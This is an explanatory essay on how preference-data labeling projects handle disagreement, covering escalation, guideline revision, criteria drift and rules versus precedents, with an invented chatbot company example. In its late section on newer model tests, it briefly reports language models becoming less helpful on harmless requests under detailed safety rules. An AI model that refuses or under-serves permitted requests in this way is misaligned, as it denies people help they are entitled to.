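Projects often respond to disagreement by collecting more votes. For the fine-tuning data in the Aya project, at least two people reviewed every template, a pattern for turning older datasets into prompts and answers. If they disagreed about removing it, a third reviewer broke the tie. Üstün and colleagues eventually removed about half of the English templates. A third vote always settles a yes-or-no dispute, but reviewers who face the next dispute have no explanation of the decision to work from.

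*ComPO* (2024), which adapts models to the preferences of online communities, gave each batch of ten examples to four labelers for its human evaluation. If agreement was very low, it brought in one or two more labelers, then kept the three who agreed with each other most. The project reasonably treated low agreement as a possible sign of careless work, but selecting labelers this way can make agreement look higher than it is. When five people choose between two answers, at least three must make the same choice, so a single item always has three labelers who agree, even if everyone chose at random. Choosing the same three labelers for all ten examples weakens this effect but doesn't remove it.

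More votes may not help the model either. *Predicting worker disagreement for more effective crowd labeling* found that removing tweets that labelers disagreed about improved a model for detecting tweet sentiment, but buying more labels for those tweets didn't. Removing disputed items from preference data is a poor choice, though, if the developer wants the model to handle such cases.

*Judgment Sieve* (2023) suggests giving labelers more context when they are unsure because information is missing, and having them discuss their conclusions when they disagree.

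### What happens when labelers argue it out?

The 2018 experiment by Schaekermann and colleagues is the most useful study of such discussions. The team recruited 316 crowdworkers for one of two tasks. Some judged whether Amazon product reviews were sarcastic, with no official definition of sarcasm. Others used a written definition to judge whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place.

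After working alone, people joined groups of three in which exactly one person disagreed with the other two. They argued in a chat window over two rounds, highlighting evidence in the text. Each then privately chose one of the two labels or a third option, "irresolvable". A dispute counted as resolved only if all three people chose the same label.

The paper reports that about half of 136 groups that began split two against one settled on the majority's original label. In the other groups, either someone still disagreed or the dissenter had persuaded the other two. At least about half of these groups therefore resolved their disputes, but the paper doesn't give the share resolved across all disputes.

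Groups were less likely to resolve a case when members blamed the dispute on personal taste, a fuzzy definition, or contradictory evidence in the text. In the team's statistical model, the odds of resolving a case were about 77% lower if everyone in the group cited a fuzzy definition than if nobody did. A group that would otherwise have a 60% chance of agreeing would then have about a 26% chance.

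Discussion worked better when someone had overlooked a detail or misread the task, which are labeler errors, than when the definition was fuzzy or the evidence was contradictory. This makes discussion less useful for edge cases, because a fuzzy definition makes a case borderline and contradictory evidence at least resembles a conflict between rules. One worker in the group with the written definition said that referring to it "made the answer clear", which can't happen when the guideline has no answer.

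Two other predictors of agreement were more surprising. Some groups became pairs when a member dropped out, and the odds of agreeing were about half as high for groups that started two against one as for pairs. Groups whose members wrote about the same amount also agreed less often, perhaps because everyone keeps writing when nobody is winning the dispute.

Discussion improved accuracy on the 25 sentences with known answers. Workers who only looked again, or who only saw that others disagreed, didn't measurably improve, although those comparison groups had just 24 and 26 people. When group members said that a case needed more expertise, the label they agreed on was less likely to be correct. A project could therefore send such cases to an expert even when its labelers agree.

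A bonus may have inflated the number of agreements by giving workers a reason to coordinate. They were offered 50 cents for each case in which everyone in the group voted for the correct answer. "Irresolvable" could also be a correct answer, which would have reduced the pressure to agree somewhat.

*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2019) tested whether crowdworkers improve more by discussing a disagreement than by reading the other side's argument. The workers judged whether sentences stated that a person had lived somewhere. Accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points among those who chatted with someone who disagreed, and by 6.8 points among those who read one written counterargument and reconsidered. In pilot tests, arguments were more persuasive when they cited the guideline, so the team gave each rule a short name that workers could use in the chat.

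Conversations took an average of 225 seconds of worker time each, compared with 14 seconds for reading and reconsidering. Workers spent much of the conversation time waiting for replies. Conversations are also hard to schedule. In the 2018 experiment, the researchers excluded 110 of 418 groups because people dropped out. *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd* (2025) proposes avoiding these problems by having each labeler debate the item with a language model at a convenient time.

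Chen and colleagues chose questions with official answers, so their gains probably overstate what discussion could do for edge cases in preference data.

### Majority votes, experts and staff

Counting votes without discussion will sometimes produce different labels than discussion would. In *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, Schaekermann, Law and colleagues had three certified sleep technologists classify 1,920 half-minute recordings by sleep stage. The technologists disagreed on 29%. The team picked 30 of those for face-to-face discussion with no time limit, and the technologists reached a unanimous decision on every one, although they were free to call a case irresolvable.

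The technologists' decisions after discussion agreed only moderately with the majority vote (kappa 0.54), and agreed with one technologist's original labels at practically chance level (0.02). That technologist may have been wrong on most of the disputed recordings, or the other two may have been more persuasive. The true sleep stage is unknown in such cases, so the study can't show that discussion was more accurate than voting.

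Discussion had a clearer advantage in a comparison of eye diagnoses that the paper cites. Krause and colleagues found that doctors who discussed photographs in person caught substantially more disease than a majority vote did. Voting also increased misses in the blood cell study.

Discussion can also save work on related items. In three of the 30 sleep cases, deciding a nearby earlier recording automatically settled the later one. Similarly, if staff decide that the chatbot may speak as the user's late grandmother, several later comparisons in the same long chat may become easy.

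Experts and staff can settle different questions. A cardiologist can say whether an amount of coffee is safe for most runners, but she has no special authority on whether the company wants its chatbot to state a specific amount. Staff can decide that, at least if the labelers' job is to apply the staff's judgment. A team lead needs information from an expert or the staff to settle either question.

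Even staff rulings aren't perfectly consistent. In OpenAI's summarization project, researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. If a labeler had escalated a comparison to one researcher, another might well have ruled the other way.

### When is escalation worth the cost?

A project should escalate an item when the expected cost of the errors it avoids is greater than the cost of the review:

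(e₁ − e₂) × C > R

Here e₁ is the chance that the labeler's own label is wrong, e₂ is the chance that the label is still wrong after review, C is the cost of a wrong label, and R is the cost of the review.

Suppose a labeler at the invented company has a 40% chance of getting the coffee comparison wrong. She can read a counterargument a colleague has already written, discuss the case with another labeler, or send it to an expert who charges $15 and is wrong 10% of the time. Assume that the first two options take as long and help as much as they did in Chen and colleagues' experiment, that both labelers spend the full 225 seconds on a discussion, and that labelers earn $20 an hour. The table shows the net benefit of each option for three possible costs of a wrong label.

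| Option | Cost of review | Reduction in error | If an error costs $10 | If it costs $50 | If it costs $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a counterargument | $0.08 | 6.8 points | **$0.60** | $3.32 | $13.52 |
| Discuss with another labeler | $2.50 | 16.7 points | −$0.83 | **$5.85** | $30.90 |
| Ask the expert | $15.00 | 30 points | −$12.00 | $0.00 | **$45.00** |

The best option depends on how much harm an error could do. A company might reasonably use counterarguments for questions of tone and experts for medical doses, even if labelers are equally unsure about both.

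The rule is harder to apply than it looks. Labelers are poor judges of how contentious a case is, so their estimates of e₁ will often be off. The cost of one wrong label among tens of thousands is also hard to estimate, and may be close to zero if the errors are random. If an uncovered case has no better answer, as Hart's view allows, a review can't make the label more accurate. The company would then be paying for consistency, which may still be worth something.

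The table also counts the benefit of each ruling for only one item. At $10 per error, asking the expert about a single comparison loses $12. But if the ruling also settles other comparisons of the same kind, each adds $3 of benefit at almost no extra cost. Five comparisons then cover the expert's fee, provided the labelers who get the other four know about the ruling.

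## How do decisions on hard cases change the guideline?

Staff can share a ruling by posting it in a channel or filing it as a precedent, but rewriting the guideline is the most lasting option. They then have to decide what to do about older labels, which may have been reasonable when annotators submitted them.

### The revision cycle

Large developers publish little about how they revise their guidelines. The steps below are pieced together from a practical handbook and from interviews with people who manage labeling, mostly for other kinds of data.

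1. Collect disputed items.
2. Find out what caused each dispute.
3. Choose a remedy, such as a new rule, a narrower definition, an added example, a new label, or the exclusion of such items.
4. Test the new wording on items that nobody used to draft it.
5. Announce the change to every labeler, with a start date.
6. Relabel the earlier data that the change affects.

*Text Annotation Handbook* (Stollenwerk, Öhman and colleagues, 2023) advises repeating this loop several times before the main labeling starts, because a late change means correcting everything labelers have already finished. Labelers first try the draft guideline together on a small batch, criticize it, and discuss the ambiguous cases. In later rounds they label separately so that the project can measure agreement. The handbook makes an exception for dropping a label or merging two labels, because a short script can usually make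 those changes without anyone rereading the items.

Finding the cause comes before choosing the remedy because disputes that look the same can need different treatment. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labeling projects. They distinguish five causes:

| Cause | What went wrong | Possible remedies |
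|---|---|---|
| Error | The labeler didn't follow the instructions | Retrain the labeler, give feedback, or filter out the labeler |
| Ambiguity | The instructions don't say enough to fix the label | Rewrite the instructions or change the set of labels |
| Impossibility | The item doesn't contain enough information | Process the data again or remove the item |
| Subjectivity | The label depends on personal values or beliefs | Rewrite the instructions or change the set of labels |
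| Identity | The wrong kind of labeler did the work, such as an AI model when the project wanted human preferences | Filter out those labelers |

Disagreement over edge cases mostly comes from ambiguity, and sometimes from subjectivity. Managers often misdiagnose it. Harvey and colleagues cite research by Zhang and others in which managers treated widespread disagreement as labeler error and refused to pay for the work. This is unfair to the labelers and leaves the bad instructions in place.

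Two checks can help with the diagnosis. An option for "this item can't be labeled" separates impossibility from ambiguity. Giving labelers the same item again after some weeks helps to separate ambiguity from subjectivity, presumably because people repeat a label that follows from their values more reliably than a guess. The second check can fail, since a labeler may settle on a private reading of a vague rule and apply it consistently. It is also rare, with only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research reporting that they measured whether labelers agree with themselves.

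### The coffee question, from dispute to relabeling

Suppose the invented company has labeled 40,000 comparisons under the first version of its guideline. A routine check finds 120 disputed pairs like the runner's coffee question, in which one answer gives an amount and the other declines to.

Staff read the labelers' comments. In 14 pairs, one labeler simply missed that the user was taking medication. Staff remove six other pairs because the prompt is too garbled to judge. The remaining 100 all depend on whether a general figure counts as medical advice. Staff use 50 of these to draft a remedy and set the other 50 aside.

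They could exclude all health questions, as NVIDIA did, but this company wants its chatbot to handle them. They instead narrow the definition of medical advice to telling users what to do about their own symptoms, illness or medication, so a general figure for healthy adults no longer counts.

However, the definition alone only turns the pair from a borderline case into an uncovered one. Once naming an amount is allowed, none of the company's five rules favors either answer (assuming that drinking a cup of coffee isn't a task that could injure someone). Staff therefore add a sentence telling labelers to prefer an answer that gives general health information over one that declines.

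Staff test the draft on the 50 pairs they put aside, using labelers who had no part in the discussion. One group uses the old guideline and matches the staff's ruling on 24 pairs, while a second group uses the new one and matches on 41. Most of the second group's nine misses involve pregnant users, because labelers can't tell whether pregnancy counts as an illness. Staff add pregnancy to the definition and test again on 50 fresh pairs, since the first 50 have influenced the wording. This time labelers match the staff's ruling on 45 pairs, but with such a small test the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%.

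Staff correct any gold labels the change affects before announcing it. Otherwise, labelers who follow the new rule would fail their quality checks.

The last step is to review the old data. A search for prompts that ask about amounts finds 900 of the 40,000 pairs. Reviewers read all 900 and find 500 in which one answer gives a figure and the other declines to give one.

| User's situation | Pairs | New rule favors | Old labels for the figure | Old labels for declining | Old labels now wrong |
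|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition mentioned | 440 | The figure | 190 | 250 | 250 |
| Illness, pregnancy or medication | 60 | Declining | 15 | 45 | 15 |
| **Total** | **500** | | **205** | **295** | **265** |

The new rule makes 265 labels wrong, which is only 0.7% of the dataset but more than half of the labels on this kind of question.

At three minutes a pair and $20 an hour, reviewing the 900 pairs costs $900, while relabeling all 40,000 would cost $40,000. But the search may have missed some affected pairs. If staff read 300 of the remaining 39,100 at random and find none affected, up to about 1%, or roughly 390 pairs, could still be affected.

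If the company skipped the relabeling, the reward model would be trained on contradictory labels. Suppose labelers then judged 110 new pairs with healthy users and chose the figure every time. Together with the old labels, the figure would have won 300 of 550 comparisons. That corresponds to a reward lead of about 0.18, which is only a slight preference for the figure despite the change in policy.

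### Where the cycle breaks down

Interviews with people who run real projects suggest that these are messier. None of the three interview studies here focuses on preference data, but the problems they describe aren't specific to one kind of label.

New edge cases keep appearing after the guideline is finished. Cha, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *The Grind for Good Data*, interviewed 19 machine learning practitioners whose projects ranged from reading checkboxes to detecting hate speech. Three said that workers often submit edge cases nobody has reported before, and that staff must make sure a new rule doesn't conflict with finished labels. Seven described revising the guideline or the labels after training a model and seeing where it failed. These revisions come very late, when there are the most existing labels to correct.

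How a project trains its labelers can affect which edge cases they report. One practitioner shows workers how to move through an item step by step, sometimes on video, and finds that they then report similar types of edge case. The practitioner counts this as a success, and it does make reports easier to group. It might also mean that workers stop noticing odd cases the demonstration didn't prepare them for.

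A revision can also raise agreement while making the labels worse. Another of Cha and colleagues' participants worried that giving every ambiguous case one fixed label makes labelers more consistent but the labels less valid, meaning that they capture less of what they are supposed to measure. A researcher interviewed by Harvey and colleagues had this problem when her team was marking gender stereotypes in trial transcripts. People couldn't agree whether an interrupted exchange should count once or three times. Treating the whole exchange as one unit improved agreement, but the labels no longer showed how often the jury heard the stereotype, which matters to its effect. In the coffee example, the rule "always prefer the shorter answer" would probably have produced near-perfect agreement too.

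Excluding items also raises the agreement score. This makes sense when the items lack necessary information, but less sense when the problem is in the instructions. Several of the researchers believed that some of their items were genuinely ambiguous, but still needed a single label for each.

Guideline revisions are often unplanned. Practitioners whom Saeeda and colleagues interviewed about driving data said that rules change in reaction to problems, sometimes without updated documents or training. One said that adding a property to the labels meant sending finished batches back for correction. Another estimated that repairing mistakes caused by tight budgets cost three times as much as labeling properly in the first place. This estimate, though only one person's, supports the handbook's advice to start early.

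### InstructGPT's moving instructions

OpenAI changed its guideline for InstructGPT while labelers were using it. Ouyang and colleagues say this was partly because they came to understand better what they wanted to measure.

Labelers originally judged whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but the team dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the answer. A toxic paragraph could do damage in a customer chatbot but be useful to someone building a toxicity filter. Labelers instead judged narrower points, including whether the answer would be inappropriate from a customer assistant, denigrated a protected group, or contained sexual or violent content. These questions are easier to answer, but nobody can work out the new labels from the old ones without rereading the answers, because a "yes" to "potentially harmful" doesn't show which kind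 of harm the labeler had in mind.

The tags for prompts also changed, which makes parts of the data hard to compare. Labelers marked 7.9% of the reward-model training prompts "ambiguous", but the test set replaces that tag with "intent unclear", also at 7.9%. The two tags are not equivalent, because a prompt can contain an ambiguous word and still have an obvious purpose.

The largest difference is that helpfulness took priority in labeling the training data, while truthfulness and harmlessness took priority in the final evaluation. The team says that the evaluation priorities reflect what it really cared about, but that using them in training would have required difficult design decisions. Because the choice was deliberate, "drift" describes it only loosely. Still, pooling the two sets of labels would cause the same problem as changing the rule halfway through.

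### How judging changes the judge

Graders' criteria sometimes change without anyone editing the guideline. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) calls this **criteria drift**. People need criteria to grade a model's outputs, but they discover those criteria by grading.

The team observed this while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build automatic checks for a model's outputs. EvalGen suggests criteria, which the user can edit, and then writes several candidate checks for each criterion. The user grades some outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match those grades.

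Nine developers tried it for up to 40 minutes each. The model had to choose up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe each one in a sentence. Although the prompt already contained explicit rules, such as not counting hashtags, participants added, removed and redefined criteria as they went. Several went back to change earlier grades.

Two participants graded five to ten outputs before choosing any criteria. One of them found rules that weren't in the prompt and said it would have been impossible to extract them all from the prompt alone. Another participant, who had started with the criteria, said the tool should force everyone to look at 20 outputs first. But those who graded first still refined their criteria afterward.

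This was a small study of developers, each working alone on a simple task, so it can't show how strongly the effect applies to labelers who work for months from someone else's guideline. Labelers have less freedom to change the criteria, but they still have to interpret them, and one researcher whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed said that her understanding of a concept changes as she labels more data. Guideline writers are more like the developers in the study. If they write rules before reading many answers, they should expect to revise them, and they may have to revise them again when a new model produces different kinds of answers.

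Criteria drift can come from learning. A labeler who has seen 200 answers that refuse to name a harmless amount may know something about refusals that she didn't know at the start. But the drift is a problem for the dataset, because her first 50 labels and her last 50 follow different standards under the same guideline. A project can check for this by mixing old items into her work without telling her. It would need roughly 200 repeated items in each period to have a good chance of detecting a fall in her agreement with herself from 90% to 80%.

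### Sorting the cases before writing the rule

If people discover their criteria by looking at cases, a project could let labelers organize the hard cases first and write the rule afterward. Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) built a crowdsourcing system, *Revolt*, on this idea. They argue that writing a complete guideline is often prohibitively hard even for concepts that seem simple, and that screening out bad workers doesn't help when honest workers interpret the concept differently.

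Revolt has three stages. Workers first vote on each item, and items with unanimous votes keep their label. When workers disagree, they explain their votes, then read each other's explanations and sort the disputed items into named groups. The person who needs the data then decides how to label each group.

In the team's experiments, this produced high-quality labels without a detailed guideline, but it cost more than ordinary crowdsourced labeling. In return, the owner of the data can later relabel a whole group of examples without collecting new data.

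In the coffee example, labelers might have sorted the 500 pairs by whether the user was healthy, pregnant, ill or on medication. Staff would then have had four decisions to make, and would have noticed pregnancy before writing the definition, not after testing it. If they changed their minds about pregnant users a year later, a script could flip the labels in that group, much as with the merged labels in the handbook. But comparisons are harder to sort than single items, because a group has to capture the difference between two answers as well as the topic of the prompt.

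A later system, DynamicLabels, uses workers' suggestions to improve the label set. Park (2024) tested it with 16 participants on two datasets and found that workers' feedback helped practitioners spot conflicts and edge cases they might have overlooked. Participants could also adopt labels that workers invented.

### How long should the guideline get?

Each round of revision tends to make the guideline longer. One of Saeeda and colleagues' interviewees said that a guideline can't be very concise and also cover every detail. Another said that defining edge cases only uncovers more exceptions. A third warned that complexity makes labels less accurate even when the data is perfect.

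The detailed guideline in Röttger and colleagues' hate speech experiment worked well, but it covered only one question. When labelers have to keep many rules in mind, each new rule may cause mistakes on items it doesn't apply to.

A simple condition captures the trade-off. If every mistake costs the same, a new rule improves the labels overall when

s × g > (1 − s) × h

Here s is the share of items the rule applies to, g is the gain in accuracy on those items, and h is the loss in accuracy on all other items because the guideline is longer. In the example, the coffee rule applies to 500 of 40,000 pairs, so s is 1.25%. It raised matches with the staff's ruling from 48% to 90%, so g is 42 percentage points. The rule is worth adding unless the extra text causes more than about one new mistake per 190 other items, which seems unlikely for two sentences.

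If a rule has the same gain but applies to only one pair in 10,000, the limit is about one new mistake in 24,000 other items. No project could measure an effect that small, and a guideline with hundreds of such rules could easily do more harm than good. But a rule that labelers hardly ever use may still be worth including if mistakes on the rare item are dangerous, as with a rule about overdoses.

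Projects can also reduce h by changing how labelers see the rules. Practitioners in the driving study recommend putting tips and examples inside the labeling tool. The tool could then show the definition of medical advice only when a prompt is about health. This works as long as the tool recognizes the topic, which it will probably fail to do most often on edge cases. Rulings on very rare cases may be better kept in a searchable file of precedents than in the guideline everyone has to read.

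### What the records should contain

Labels from different versions of a guideline look identical unless someone records the version. One practitioner in the driving study said the team couldn't trace which version had caused which problem. Others recommended logging every change and linking each batch of labels to the version its labelers followed. Much published data lacks even a guideline. Harvey and colleagues cite a review of datasets labeled for negation, such as "not" and "never", in which a third came without one.

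For the coffee rule, a useful record could be quite short:

| What to record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version and start date | Version 2, from March 1 |
| Change | Narrower definition of medical advice, and a preference for giving general health information |
| Reason | 100 disputed pairs about general figures |
| Who decided | Policy staff, after a cardiologist advised on safe amounts |
| Test | 45 of 50 new pairs matched the ruling |
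| Earlier labels | 900 pairs reviewed and 265 labels changed, with the originals kept |
| Exclusions | 6 pairs removed because the prompt was unreadable |
| Known weakness | The search may have missed up to about 390 affected pairs |

Every label also needs its own guideline version number, because labelers rarely all switch to a new version on the same day. Keeping the original labels lets a later user undo the ruling, or study how people judged the question before the company had a policy on it. If evaluators and training-data labelers follow different instructions, as at OpenAI, the documentation should include both sets.

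These records matter most to people who weren't involved in the labeling. Someone who opens the company's data two years later will see that labelers mostly chose to decline in February and mostly chose the figure in March. Without the version numbers, the change looks like careless labeling or a sudden shift in public taste.

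## Should decisions be kept as rules or as precedents?

Staff recorded the coffee ruling as a few lines in the guideline. They could instead have filed the runner's case with the decision and its reasons, and left later labelers to work out how it applied to their own items. Law uses both methods. A statute sets a general rule, while a court's decision in one dispute becomes a precedent for later ones.

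### One ruling, stored two ways

Suppose staff at the invented company rule on the grandmother conversation. They prefer the answer that stays in character throughout, because the user is an adult who knows she is talking to a chatbot and nothing she wrote suggests she is isolated.

The ruling could be kept as a rule, such as "If a user asks the chatbot to play someone, prefer the answer that stays in character." It could also be kept as a precedent, which would consist of the conversation, the two answers, the decision and both reasons.

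A second user makes the same request but mentions that she hasn't spoken to anyone in three weeks. The rule still favors staying in character. A labeler with the precedent can see that one of the reasons for it no longer holds and set it aside, which lawyers call distinguishing a precedent. The labeler can then prefer the answer that suggests calling a friend, or escalate the pair.

Staff could have written an exception for isolated users into the rule, but only if they had thought of those users in advance. The rule works better when a third user wants the chatbot to talk like a pirate, because a labeler can use it to judge that pair in seconds. A labeler with only the precedent has to find it and then decide whether the pirate case is similar enough to the grandmother case.

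### Do precedents help people decide?

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, compared precedents with written rules, using both people and a language model. An earlier version of the paper circulated in 2023. Their method has three steps:

1. Software converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. It then retrieves the 15 past cases closest to the new one.
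2. The labeler marks each retrieved case as a precedent, if its circumstances are similar enough to support the same decision, or as not applying.
3. The most common decision among the selected precedents becomes the label. In a tie, the closest case wins.

If the labeler selects none of the 15 cases, the formula treats them all as tied. The decision then apparently follows the closest case, even though the labeler has just rejected it.

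One task was to decide whether to keep or remove comments in the Reddit communities r/Games, r/Coronavirus and r/AmItheAsshole (where people ask strangers to judge their personal conflicts). The correct answer was whatever the moderators had done. The other task was to rate the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. The correct answer was the average rating from either people who had been targets of toxic content or people who had seen it but never been targeted.

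Chen and Zhang recruited 35 people from the Reddit communities and 60 crowdworkers who belonged to the two rating groups. Each person judged ten items using either precedents or written rules. The written rules were either the community's published rules or a list of toxicity guidelines. GPT-4 Turbo did the same tasks. The table shows how much more accurate decisions were with precedents than with rules, in percentage points.

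| Group | People | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, seen but not targeted | +16.7 | +23.6 |
| Toxicity, seen and targeted | +19.1 | +20.8 |
| r/Coronavirus | +23.3 | +23.9 |
| r/Games | +16.0 | +32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | +3.3 (not significant) | +10.6 (not significant) |

Some samples were tiny. The human result for r/Coronavirus, for example, comes from a single batch of ten comments. Chen and Zhang suspect that r/AmItheAsshole differs because its moderators are lenient even in doubtful cases.

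Participants who worked with precedents also gave their own verdict after reading the cases, which didn't have to follow the precedents they had selected. In the four successful groups, these free verdicts weren't significantly more accurate than verdicts based on written rules. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from mechanically counting the precedents' decisions, not from reading similar cases. In r/AmItheAsshole, by contrast, free verdicts were 20 points more accurate than rule-based ones.

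This makes the comparison less even than it looks, because people with written rules always decided freely. The precedents also came from the same moderators and raters whose decisions counted as correct, so they reflected unwritten habits that a short list of public rules leaves out. A real file of rulings would have that advantage too, but a detailed guideline might have removed much of the difference, as one did in Röttger and colleagues' hate speech experiment.

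Fifteen cases were often more than necessary. In simulations with fewer cases, accuracy leveled off at three for one toxicity group and at five for r/Coronavirus, but was still rising at ten for r/Games. With only one or three cases, the results were unpredictable.

### Building the file in advance

A project doesn't have to wait for labelers to escalate cases. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, propose a way to build a file of precedents beforehand, and illustrate it with requests for legal advice:

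1. The team collected 33 seed cases, many of them from the Reddit forum r/legaladvice. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells user data and shows ads asks what the company's legal strategy should be.
2. Twenty legal experts met in six online workshops to discuss five types of answer: a policy warning, a refusal, general advice, specific advice that cites facts, and a follow-up question. They identified the key dimensions, meaning the facts that affect which types are appropriate. For the game company, these include where it operates, whether minors play, and what data its advertisers collect.
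3. GPT-4 rewrites a seed case along one dimension. For the advertisers, it produced three versions: they collect no data, they collect data but keep it to themselves, or they collect data and share it with the company.
4. Members of the public rate how appropriate each type of answer is, and how likely it is to harm them or others who ask the same question. They can also correct the details of a variant.

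The variants would be especially useful to a labeler. If the public accepted specific advice in the first two versions but not the third, she could see that data sharing is the fact that matters. She couldn't learn that from a single ruling on the original question. However, Feng and colleagues only propose the process and don't test whether anyone decides better with the finished file.

Caputo objects to the second step. As the legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out, any two cases are alike in countless ways, so reasoning from precedent needs a standard for which similarities matter. In Feng and colleagues' process, the experts set that standard, and Caputo thinks this excludes other people's perspectives before the public has judged anything.

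Caputo would have the public choose principles, such as fairness, and have a language model write example cases for each one. People would then decide the cases and give their reasons. If people with different principles reach the same verdict, the project can store it without settling whose principle is right. Sunstein calls this kind of agreement "incompletely theorized."

For example, one staff member might favor the grandmother ruling out of respect for the user's wishes, and another because staying in character comforts her. The company can file the ruling even though their reasons differ. But the two may disagree on the next case if the user is isolated, because their reasons can then lead to different answers.

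Caputo's essay, written in spring 2024, contains no experiments, and Caputo has since begun working with the team it criticizes. The objection to relying on experts is strongest for questions of value. It is weaker for questions of fact. For example, a lawyer knows that privacy laws differ between states, which a public vote might never bring up.

### Newer tests, mostly on models

*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) provides the best evidence for combining rules and precedents. It tested two models, Jev and Laya, which take ordinary text as input but output only a choice or a number. Each model had to pick the rule a post broke or indicate that it broke none. The table shows accuracy with the full list of rules, with and without the five most similar past decisions.

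| Test | Jev, rules only | Jev, rules and precedents | Laya, rules only | Laya, rules and precedents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six large Reddit communities | 52.7% | 65.1% | 38.1% | 36.7% |
| Wider Reddit test set | 48.4% | 53.6% | 35.8% | 37.1% |
| Facebook's 41 hate speech policies | 29.4% | 51.6% | 6.2% | 15.5% |

Precedents clearly helped Jev, but Laya's results hardly changed on Reddit and stayed poor on Facebook's policies. Whether precedents help therefore depends on who uses them, which may also be true of labelers.

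*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared detailed safety rules with a short instruction plus example cases. Putting the detailed rules in the prompt made all three models tested less helpful on harmless requests. Fine-tuning two of the models with cases made their answers safer and more helpful than fine-tuning them with detailed rules. However, the version with cases also had far fewer rules, so the benefit could come from the shorter instructions rather than the cases.

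Precedents can also make it easier to change a policy. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a moderation system from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu that classifies each new post by a vote among the labels of the 16 most similar posts in a store of 40,000. A policy change altered the correct label for 20% of the posts in the team's dataset. The team edited the stored labels without retraining, and the system's average recall, the share of each category it correctly identified, fell only from 83.9% to 82.8%. A fine-tuned model's recall fell from 76.6% to 65.6%. Someone still had to supply the new labels, for about 8,000 stored posts if the changes were evenly spread.

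### What can go wrong with a file of precedents

Precedents can contradict each other. A majority vote among them nearly always gives an answer, but the answer depends on which cases are in the file. Suppose staff decide one case wrongly, and three near-copies of it enter the file with the same label. If a search returns those three and two correct cases, the wrong label gets three votes to two. Lu and colleagues warn about this and recommend keeping stored cases distinct and balancing the number with each label. Rules can conflict too, and a contradiction between precedents at least shows staff where they need a new ruling.

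The search software also has a lot of influence, because it determines which cases the labeler sees. Lu and colleagues tested different ways of describing a post before searching for similar ones. When the search used the raw content, 66.0% of the posts that the system passed as safe were safe, compared with 85.6% when it used a structured description that quotes the suspicious phrases.

Each case in their system has its own similarity threshold, and a post that meets none of these thresholds goes to a person. This catches posts unlike any stored case, but not near-copies with one decisive difference. For example, the conversation with the isolated user would probably bring up the original grandmother ruling as its closest match.

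In that situation, a labeler may copy the decision without its reason. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in models that decide refund requests under a written policy. In one request, a customer had bought a game nine days earlier and played it for three hours before an update removed an advertised feature. The policy guarantees a refund only if the customer has played for less than two hours, and leaves other requests to discretion.

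DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was given three past cases with the same complaint, each with a good reason for denial, such as the customer having played for 120 hours. When the cases were recorded as denials, the model approved the new request in none of six tries. When only the recorded decisions were changed to approvals, it approved the request in all six, even though the cases still included the reasons for denial.

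Switching the decisions recorded in past cases raised approval by 42 percentage points for DeepSeek and 33 for GPT-5.6 Luna across 65 requests, which were chosen because they were close calls for DeepSeek. In a separate run, the effect on DeepSeek fell from 43 points to 9 when the past cases were near-copies of a different request.

The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When the cases were shown without their decisions, DeepSeek approved new requests 26 points less often after seeing cases that deserved approval than after seeing cases that deserved denial, perhaps because the new request looked weaker by comparison. The effect was about as large for requests that human judges would have approved, so DeepSeek wasn't simply correcting mistaken approvals.

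Each past decision could be stored with its reason, and labelers could be required to check that the reason still holds. No published study seems to have tested whether this works. The past cases in the experiments by Yao and colleagues and by Chen and Zhang came without reasons. Lu and colleagues store reasons for later audits, but the reasons don't affect the vote.

Early mistakes can also persist, because a wrong ruling influences later ones, which may then be added to the file. Yao and colleagues tried having a model re-decide each retrieved case from its facts before showing it. With a quarter of the stored labels wrong, they hoped this would reduce the shift caused by wrong labels by at least 70%, but the estimated reductions were 31–50%, partly because the checking model made its own mistakes. A further analysis of only the effect of the wrong stored labels suggested that checking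 removed most of it. A mistaken rule can affect even more items than a mistaken precedent, but staff can correct it by editing one sentence and relabeling the items it covered.

A large file is also hard to audit. At a minute per case, reading 40,000 cases would take 667 hours, and the reader still might not be able to say what the policy is. Checking a single label is easier, as Chen and Zhang note, because the labeler has marked the precedents she relied on. With a written guideline, anyone can read the policy, but individual labels are harder to check because labelers don't normally record which rule they applied.

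### Which form suits which edge case?

The evidence for precedents is strongest for borderline cases. Chen and Zhang found gains on questions that depend on vague standards, such as whether a post is toxic or a comment suits a community. A rule is still better when the same borderline question keeps coming up and the answer depends on a fact that staff can name. The coffee question affected 500 pairs, and the answer depended mostly on the user's health, so a short rule settled most of them.

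For conflict cases, the choice depends on whether one goal should always take priority. If the company wants a warning about bleach no matter how short an answer the user requested, its guideline should rank safety above length. If the right balance varies with the danger, a few decided cases, some favoring safety and some favoring length, would probably guide labelers better. This is only an argument, since none of these studies reports results for conflict cases separately.

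When the guidelines don't cover a common case, such as the choice between a jokey and a heartfelt birthday message, they need a new rule, because labelers can't look up a precedent every time. For rare cases, it is safer to start with a precedent, because staff don't yet know which facts matter. After ruling on several similar cases, they can write a rule that explains the rulings and keep the cases as examples. *CHAIRO* (2026) trains a content moderation model to work in a similar way, by deriving a rule from similar cases before it decides.

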